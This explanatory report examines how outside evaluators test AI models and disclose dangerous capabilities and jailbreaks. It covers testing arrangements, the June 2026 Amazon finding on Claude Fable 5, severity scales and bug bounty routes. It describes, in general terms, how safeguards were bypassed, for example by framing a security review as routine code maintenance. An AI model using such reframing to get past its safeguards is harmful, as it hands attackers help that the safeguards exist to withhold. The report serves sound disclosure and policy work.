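# Disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities found by evaluators outside the developer's control

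## Who tests AI models outside the developer's control, and whom they can tell

A dangerous capability of an AI model is an ability that could materially help someone cause serious harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or assisting with weapons development. The model's developer, the company or group that trained it, usually looks for such abilities before release. Academics, specialist nonprofits, contractors, rival companies, cloud providers and governments also look for them. These outside evaluators sometimes find a dangerous capability, or find that the measures against harmful use do not hold. What they may or must do with the finding depends on where they ran the test, what they signed and which country's law applies. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the specialist field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide (*This is how evaluators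 test if an AI model is safe*).

### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A dangerous capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it tries. The evaluator chooses tasks that stand in for steps towards harm, gives the model tools and a computing budget, lets it make several attempts and scores the results, often against human experts. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, uses 70 short security tasks that run from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. It also uses a simulated company network, described in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, on which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Other evaluations measure how well people perform with a model's help. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols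 for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that should stop a model from giving harmful help. Someone testing them assumes the model is able to give such help and, acting as an attacker, looks for a jailbreak, which is a way to get past the safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. Testers usually measure safeguards by how much effort it takes to get past them. UK AISI's experts needed ten minutes and a publicly known technique to get past one leading system's safeguards on biology, but more than seven hours and a new technique for another system released six months later. They found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested for a report covering models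 up to October 2025. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* asks developers to begin by writing down what their safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop. Without such a statement, it is hard to say whether a given jailbreak counts as a failure.

Safeguards can interfere with capability tests because a model that refuses a task scores zero, just like a model that cannot do it. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that the safeguards on a public service can hide how capable the underlying model is. Evaluators therefore ask for versions without them. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, tested both capabilities and safeguards in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).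 They ran the American models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most those models could do. Separately, they reported that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had not prevented it from attempting to develop attacks on software.

Weak safeguards and dangerous capabilities need different remedies, which matters for disclosure. A developer can often adjust a filter that a jailbreak gets past. There is no comparable fix for a model that is good at chemistry, though its developer can add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back. Companies tend to assess a model's capabilities first and then its mitigations, according to the *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A good result on one assessment is poor evidence about the other. UK AISI found almost no correlation between models' scores on a standard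 science benchmark and their resistance to attacks in a public competition.

### Four testing arrangements

The most familiar arrangement is a test through the developer's own service. The evaluator sends requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can log them. It can also monitor what users do, ban accounts, change the safeguards and withdraw the model altogether, so this is where it has the best chance of fixing what an evaluator finds. It is also where the evaluator is most exposed. A careful test of safeguards looks a good deal like an attack, and Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, point out that terms of service may prohibit reverse engineering or automated data collection. They want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers who act in good faith and follow the rules. (Laws can offer the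 same protection.)

An evaluator who works with the developer's agreement may get much more access than an ordinary customer. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs, from grey-box access, which adds limited views of its internal workings and the chance to train it further. White-box access opens the internal workings fully, though the model can stay on the developer's servers while the evaluator works through a controlled interface. Deeper access makes findings more reliable, but it also increases the damage a leak could do. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements among the protections, so evaluators with deeper access may be bound by contracts that make their findings harder to publish.

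When a cloud company hosts a model, the developer may not have the records of its use. On Bedrock, through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to many companies' models, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore sees no logs, prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Data protection*. For a time after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, however, customers could use it on Bedrock only if they agreed to let AWS share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic. Securosis, a security research firm, objected that week and noticed that AWS said the data left AWS's security boundary, while Anthropic said it stayed within the customer's AWS environment. An earlier version of AWS's *Data retention* contained the same consent setting for certain models.

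AWS has since stopped this sharing. According to its current *Data retention* page, AWS stores all prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days and may review them itself, but does not pass them to Anthropic. Some customers can get an exemption from the storage. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the traffic that its automated classifiers flag, according to the European edition of its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Classifiers presumably flag requests about dangerous capabilities, so an evaluator using Bedrock may well leave a record with Amazon but none with the developer. The developer can still fix the model, but somebody has to tell it about the problem, and the fix reaches the cloud service's customers only once the hosted copy changes too.

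Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters (its weights). An evaluator can therefore test the model on its own machines, where the developer can't observe the test, and can inspect or retrain the model without asking permission. UK AISI did not use the developers' own services when it tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, for its comparison of open and closed models. The models refused few requests, and UK AISI got around those refusals easily. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot change the copies people already have.

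In the last arrangement, the test runs on a government's system or on one that a sponsor provides. In May 2026 CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release, some of it in classified environments. Developers frequently supply CAISI with models that have reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. On such a system, the developer may know only what officials choose to pass on. Anthropic has told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon deploys its technology, the company cannot see how it is used or shut it down, as Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, so it had a strong reason to stress how little control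 it keeps, and the filing concerned models in use rather than tests. But the developer would be equally unable to see a test on the same machines, and a fix depends on officials reporting the problem and then installing a new version.

In a sponsored evaluation, where a government agency or company pays for or hosts the test, the terms may limit what the tester can say about the result, even if none of it is classified.

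### Who can receive a finding, and what they can do

The developer is the obvious first recipient of a report, since it can change the model's safeguards, ban abusive accounts, delay a release or withdraw the model. It can do none of this for weights already in circulation, so a report mostly helps with the next model.

Other developers who learn of a problem can check whether their own models share it. In March 2025, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats to their models and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that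 members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. But xAI and the Chinese developers are not members. The agreement is also only between companies, so an independent researcher who reports a jailbreak to one member depends on that member to pass it on.

A government can brief its own agencies, warn operators of important systems and prepare defences. CAISI, for instance, convenes a group of national security experts from across the US government who give feedback on its tests. Governments also have powers that no other recipient has. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 after Amazon raised concerns about the model's safeguards with senior officials (Financial Express, *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*).

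Information can reach officials through a voluntary briefing or through an incident report, which a law or an order requires after a defined event. The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep the two separate and the reporting duties narrow, arguing that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal obligation. This worry is plausible, but it comes from the companies that would have to file the reports.

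Publication lets other researchers check the result, lets customers decide whether to trust the model, and gives people who defend computer networks some warning, though attackers can read it too. UK AISI measured how far GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models partly to give defenders that warning. It found a gap of four to seven months, which is roughly how long defenders have before models with similar attacking skill become available without the same safeguards.

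### Coordinated disclosure and embargoes

The custom in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw first tells whoever can fix it, and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. The period when everyone who knows keeps the finding from the public is called the embargo.

The processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre are a well-known example. In June 2017 a Google researcher told Intel, AMD and Arm that programs could trick their processors into revealing memory that should have been off limits. Chip companies and operating system makers worked on fixes under an embargo that was due to end on 9 January 2018. The researchers published on 3 January instead, after outsiders noticed odd changes to the Linux operating system and began to guess the reason. By then the manufacturers had had seven months' notice.

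When a flaw affects many companies, the finder can also report it to a clearinghouse, which assesses reports and passes them to everyone affected. CERT/CC at Carnegie Mellon University does this for software.

### How AI findings differ from software flaws

The custom is based on the expectation that a fix will come and that the details will be much less dangerous once people install it. Neither assumption is safe for an AI model.

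The finding may itself be hazardous information. If a model has produced accurate instructions for making a dangerous pathogen, the transcript is just as dangerous after the developer has repaired the model, whereas a description of a software flaw is of little use against a machine that has the fix. An embargo therefore does not make the transcript safe to publish. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers redact sensitive material that is not central to the results, or restrict the riskiest reports to evaluators with strong security. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks altogether. With such precautions, outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion.

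A second difficulty is that one jailbreak may work on many companies' models. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable and complain that researchers often report them to only one developer, if they report them at all. The chip flaws Meltdown and Spectre also affected several manufacturers, so the difference is one of degree, but a handful of chip companies is easy to list. AI models are built into many other products, often without the public knowing, and it is hard to identify everyone who needs a warning. Publishing once the first developer has a fix could expose all the others.

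Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been released. Users of ordinary software generally want a security fix, even if they are slow to install it, because the flaw puts them at risk. With an open-weight model, the person who would have to install better safeguards may be the person they are meant to stop, who can keep the old copy or strip the safeguards out of the new one. Because a developer's patch cannot be relied on to remove the danger, an embargo on such a finding can at best give others time to prepare, such as the operators of networks that the model could help to attack.

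So the software custom does not settle whom an evaluator should tell, and practice varies a great deal from one case to another. Five questions make the cases comparable:

1. Who found what: a dangerous capability, a failure of safeguards, or both?
2. On whose system did the test run?
3. Whom did the finder tell, and in what order?
4. What law or contract required the finder to tell someone, or forbade it?
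5. What happened next?

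## Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 and the June 2026 suspension

In June 2026, a finding by Amazon researchers led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an AI model that was already on sale. Anthropic released the model on 9 June, took it offline for every customer on 12 June and brought it back on 1 July. Amazon is an unusual outside evaluator because it has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service.

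### The release and Amazon's finding

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model that Tuesday. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for trusted partners to use Anthropic's models to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic had repeatedly said that models of this class were too good at hacking for general release. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that might help a cyberattack.

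Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers overcautious. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they also block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones, so someone who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only harmless material. Users found the overblocking annoying, and security professionals joked about it on launch day.

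Anthropic had given government officials the release date several times and they had not objected, a source close to the company told Axios. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch, and that none of them found a universal jailbreak. UK AISI did, however, have a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days had extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent, according to Anthropic's documentation for the model as summarised in *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from CNAS, a Washington think tank.

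Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, has given the fullest public description of Amazon's finding, based on the research paper, which Anthropic showed her. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but produced repairs when the researchers framed the job as ordinary maintenance. To repair a flaw, a model first has to find it. The researchers then turned the model's output into scripts that test the repairs, which took several manual steps.

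Anthropic later added that in one case the model had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, a detail missing from its first statement. Even so, the researchers had found a failure of safeguards, not a new dangerous capability. Everyone involved already knew that the underlying model could find and exploit software flaws. They disagreed about how much of that ability the technique had made available to an ordinary Fable user.

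### Who heard first, and where the test ran

Amazon probably told Anthropic before it told the government. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" of the jailbreak. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject. They encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos, and the two spoke the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies, were a concern.

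Other coverage is less clear, and some of it contradicts this account. Three days before that article, Kahn (2026) wrote in *‘Fix this code’* that nobody knew when Amazon first contacted Anthropic. A story from TheStreet, carried by the Miami Herald as *Anthropic launches new safety classifier to block jailbreak technique Amazon flagged* (2026), says Amazon's engineers reported to the Commerce Department on 12 June "rather than to Anthropic directly". It deserves less weight because it gives no source for this and does not mention Jassy's conversations of the previous day.

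Anthropic's statement of 12 June offers some indirect support for the first account. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but also that it had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. If officials had not given Anthropic the report, Amazon presumably had. However, The Atlantic, in a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced, described the document as the White House's report, which leaves some doubt about who supplied it. This does not prove that Anthropic heard before Jassy's call. If it did, it had at most two days' notice, because the model had been released only on Tuesday, whereas the makers of the chips affected by Meltdown and Spectre had seven months.

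It is still unknown whose systems Amazon used for its tests. Fable 5 was available both from Anthropic directly and through Amazon's cloud. Moussouris says the researchers gave the same prompts to Mythos, which suggests they also had access through Glasswing, where Amazon had been a partner since April. Knowing whose systems they used would show whether Anthropic could have spotted the tests in its own records. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and Bedrock's data-sharing condition was in force at the time, but Amazon's researchers may have worked under different terms.

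It is also unclear whether Amazon acted on its own initiative. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would not confirm that it had tested the model, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026). It said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. No law or contract requiring or forbidding Amazon to report the finding has come to light.

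### The directive of 12 June

At least five companies besides Amazon called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). CNAS wrote that researchers at several of these companies had also jailbroken the model, but Axios reported only the calls.

The administration and Anthropic describe Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. The directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get the government's approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever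 that person was.

Export controls include a "deemed exports" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as sending it abroad. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. The government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

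The government never published a technical case, so its reasons are known mostly from officials' remarks. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An official added that other companies' models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the level Mythos had set.

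This is a stronger case than Anthropic's defenders tended to admit. Anthropic had said the underlying model was too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards kept the public from having access to it. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. Officials who could not tell within a day how far the bypass went had some reason to want the model offline while they found out. The allegation that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak is much weaker. Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected this, but Semafor could not establish what evidence there was. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

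Relations between Anthropic and the government were already bad before Amazon called, partly because of the Pentagon's supply chain label. Officials had also approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute.

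Anthropic replied on the evening of the directive that the jailbreak was narrow. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that the flaws it exposed were minor, already known and ones other public models could find. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users, no developer could release a new model. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process based on technical facts. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers not designed for models people use over the internet.

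### Moussouris's review and Anthropic's retest

Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that Amazon had bypassed anything. She argued that people who defend software need a model that can repair flaws, explain the repairs and write tests to confirm that they work. In her view, the behaviour in the paper could not "meaningfully be fixed", and any attempt would make the model worse at defence.

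Moussouris is well qualified to judge, having co-written the international standards on vulnerability disclosure and helped renegotiate earlier export controls on intrusion software. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her for the review. But Anthropic chose her, and no other outsider could check her reading against the paper. An unnamed source told Axios that officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat", and Kahn reports the suggestion that Anthropic's decision to involve her helped bring on the export controls.

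Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, and about 100 security professionals signed it. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good but not uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that taking them away hurts defenders while Chinese models improve. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that the other signatories had not read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore good evidence of what security professionals think of the policy, but little evidence about this particular jailbreak.

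In a fuller retest published on 30 June, Anthropic found that less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Only one of those flaws had an exploit demonstration. All eight other models that Anthropic tried produced the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

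The retest largely rules out that Amazon's researchers had extracted something only Mythos could provide. The researchers used known and planted flaws, which suit an experiment because the right answers are available. Such flaws are a poor test of whether the same technique would also have led Fable to reveal an obscure flaw that no other model could find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such ability, but the company ran the retest itself and had an interest in that result.

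### The way back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington that weekend. Talks ended on Tuesday 16 June with the controls still in place, but by 18 June Politico was reporting work on a deal. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a first group of government-approved organisations. This group numbered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day to users worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft was to follow.

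In the meantime, Anthropic had worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging than before. Moussouris was therefore half right, because Anthropic could block the technique but made the model less useful to the people it was supposed to help. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique Amazon described, and an attacker who knows about the classifier will try something else.

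CAISI researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the Commerce Department restricted the model. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI approved the new safeguards before the controls were lifted. Anthropic mentions the testing and agreement but does not mention approval.

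Anthropic also made several promises to the US government. The main one on disclosure is to investigate quickly and notify the "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse. It also promised to give them the new safeguards it builds in response for independent testing, to send them its reports on malicious use before publication, and to take part in a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities set up by an executive order of 2 June 2026.

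Anthropic also promised to give selected government bodies access, before release, to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security. They will also get access to the models' safeguards and help from Anthropic staff. The company will set aside computing power for the government's tests and research. These commitments are voluntary. Anthropic set no deadline for notifying officials and did not define a significant jailbreak, so it still decides which findings to report to them.

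Anthropic opened a programme for researchers outside government to report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It runs on HackerOne, a platform through which companies receive reports of security flaws. What researchers may publish after submitting a report depends on the programme's confidentiality terms. Anthropic said it was also creating a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

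### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had spent much of June arguing over how serious the jailbreak was, with no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic began to draft a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, soon after Fable's return. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

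A rater scores four things and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. It gets the top score if the output is as good as an expert's or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences. Unreliable output lowers the score, because the attacker then needs expertise to pick out what works.
- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability gets zero.
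- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public method gets the full score, and one that a trusted finder keeps confidential gets zero.

If the capability gain is zero, raters assign CJS-0 without scoring the other three factors. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level. Raters may raise it, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

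The same output can get a lower severity rating over time because raters compare the gain with the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but it would score zero today because every vulnerability scanner detects Log4Shell.

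The Frontier Model Forum followed in November 2026 with version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. It uses nearly the same four criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. The first two measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Capability gain again matters most and limits the effect of the other scores. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scored zero may still be harmful, but is a matter for ordinary security practice. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

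The table below applies the Forum's 0-to-3 scores to Amazon's finding and to a hypothetical universal jailbreak of Fable 5. The nonprofit FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model* (2026) reports that FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models and found no universal jailbreak in Fable 5. In the hypothetical case, a specialist team finds one after months of work and tells only Anthropic. The scores are illustrative, not official ratings, and those in the first column assume that Anthropic's retest was correct.

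| Criterion | Amazon's finding | Imaginary universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker public models found the same flaws | 3: the user gets roughly what the model can do without safeguards |
| Breadth | 1: several flaws, but closely related tasks | 3: works for unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | 1: a simple request, then several manual steps | 3: a novice gets a working attack with little effort |
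| Discoverability | 3: an ordinary request, later described in the press | 0: months of expert work, kept confidential |

Amazon's finding is at the bottom of the scale even though almost anyone could have found the technique by chance. That result depends entirely on the first row, capability gain. An official who believed that the same request would also have uncovered flaws only Mythos can find might score capability gain at 2. The total would then be 7 out of 12, not far below the universal jailbreak's 9, though the sums are only a rough guide because capability gain carries extra weight. If someone posted the universal jailbreak online, its total would rise to 12 without any change in the model or the technique.

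### What a severity standard would have changed

A standard would have helped most on the Friday. Anthropic was saying that day that other models could do the same thing, but this did not persuade officials. If both sides had agreed beforehand to assess first how much capability a model adds beyond other models, the government would have had to request or run that comparison before deciding anything. Anthropic would also have known what evidence to produce. Its detailed results came 18 days after the shutdown, although the tests probably did not take long.

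Agreed levels could also have made it easier to choose an intermediate response. CNAS lists several, from fixing the specific jailbreak to limiting access to users with verified identities, with a complete shutdown as the most extreme option. It proposes four criteria that overlap with Anthropic's. One difference is that CNAS considers whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also when the model acts as an agent over a long task. That seems useful for assessing cyberattacks, which usually take many steps.

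But the two sides would still have had to agree on the facts behind the scores, and it is unclear who has the final say under Anthropic's draft. They could also have had the same dispute over the rule that raters can raise a level but not lower it. One reason raters can raise a level is that a jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris said nearly the same thing about Amazon's finding, but as a reason to leave the model alone.

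CNAS proposes that CAISI and the NSA receive reports, reproduce the attacks and assess their severity, so that the developer would not be rating attacks on its own product. However, Anthropic might not see the NSA as neutral if the agency had indeed been lobbying for export controls before the model was released.

A score for the jailbreak would also have left out some of the officials' concerns. They objected to the power of the model behind the safeguards and to Anthropic's refusal to pause, and they already distrusted the company over its handling of Mythos. The Commerce Department does not have to follow any rating, and CNAS accepts that even a standing process would only inform the government's decision.

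The four criteria also don't cover whom a finder should tell. Amazon's report reached the Treasury because Amazon's chief executive happened to be on a call about something else. Anthropic has since promised to pass significant jailbreaks on to officials, but Amazon and the other companies that called officials in Washington that week made no promise to tell the developer first.

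## Jailbreak reports by independent researchers to AI companies

Independent researchers have to report jailbreaks through whatever channel the developer offers the public, such as an email address, a feedback button or an application form for a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. They lack the access of Amazon's chief executive, who could raise a jailbreak with the Treasury Secretary by telephone. Companies designed most bounty programmes for ordinary security flaws, such as ways into other people's accounts, and many exclude jailbreaks.

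### Barton-Cooper's report to xAI

Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety nonprofit MATS, has found serious universal jailbreaks in several families of models. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a report of one to xAI, the developer of Grok, which has since become SpaceXAI. The email contained screenshots of extremely harmful answers, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear, step-by-step guidance on building a hugely destructive chemical weapon. The only reply was automated, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. (Adam Gleave, the co-author, heads FAR.AI.)

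The email went to the safety address that xAI gives for problems with its models, which its bounty program excludes. xAI gave the same address for jailbreaks in a security notice valid until June 2026. In that notice, xAI offered $10,000 to $20,000 for a critical flaw in one of its products and gave detailed advice on how to write the report, but for jailbreaks it gave only the address and did not promise a reply.

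Barton-Cooper had no known legal duty to report the jailbreak and apparently signed no confidentiality agreement, so nothing prevented a public essay about the episode ten months later. The essay leaves out the technique. xAI may have read the email and fixed the model without replying. But a researcher who gets no reply can't tell whether the flaw still exists, and so can't judge when it is safe to publish.

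Some researchers take jailbreaks to the press. In July 2026 the security firm Mindgard gave a news outlet a simple prompt that made Grok produce sexual and violent images, according to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026). The same jailbreak had already worked on ChatGPT. Press attention may well get a faster response than an email, but going to the press with a jailbreak that produces weapon instructions would be reckless unless the journalists could be trusted to keep the prompt secret.

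Connections at AI companies give researchers limited help in reporting jailbreaks. FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and Gleave knows people at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that these companies listen, but dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. The two have often had to contact someone they knew on the relevant team before a report got any attention.

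### What the five companies accept

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for jailbreaks, but only for universal ones that defeat their biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. Accepted applicants get a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with the current classifiers, and they can submit reports at any time. Anthropic alone decides whether the answers they obtain are detailed and accurate enough to qualify, using an internal rubric.

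OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into a permanent private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. The programme started with GPT-5.6 and is meant to continue with later models. The previous round, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, opened in April. Testers had to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five of OpenAI's questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Only the first person to succeed would receive the full reward, but partial success could earn a smaller award.

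Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe these programmes as covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' own terms mention only biology. Someone with a jailbreak like the one Barton-Cooper sent to xAI would therefore have to show that it also works on biological questions, as a truly universal jailbreak might. A jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons would earn nothing, however dangerous it was.

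OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March covers cases in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent, and OpenAI may make an exception to the jailbreak exclusion for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. In terms dated May 2026, Anthropic gives an email address for jailbreak reports and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. This address, like one xAI used to have, lets researchers outside the private bounties report a weapons jailbreak directly, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate the problem when they write that such researchers have nowhere to do so. Anthropic's terms do not make clear whether its bounty commitments, such as acknowledging a report within three business days, apply to jailbreaks sent to that address. Anthropic also has a newer programme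 for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement.

Google introduced a separate bounty for AI flaws in October 2025 that excluded jailbreaks, though the company encouraged researchers to report them by other means, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Meta limited its bounty to privacy and security problems, such as extracting a model's training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that Google, Meta and SpaceXAI still excluded jailbreaks.

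| Route for a jailbreak | Who may submit | Confidentiality agreement | Who grades severity | What the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | Anthropic, with a private rubric | That the programme exists and that they take part in it |
| Anthropic, email address | Anyone | None mentioned | Anthropic; no criteria given | Unclear |
| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Yes | OpenAI, with a private rubric | No findings, under the April 2026 terms |
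| Google, feedback in its products | Users | None mentioned | No grading offered | No terms given |
| Meta | No dedicated route known | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI, email address | Anyone | None mentioned | No grading offered | No terms given |

These five are among the better known companies, and smaller ones often offer less. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that only 16% of vendors specified which AI problems they would accept. Another 44% did not mention AI, and 39% either dismissed reports about AI or had no way to receive them. Vendors and researchers both concentrated on technical flaws, although most observed incidents involved harmful content.

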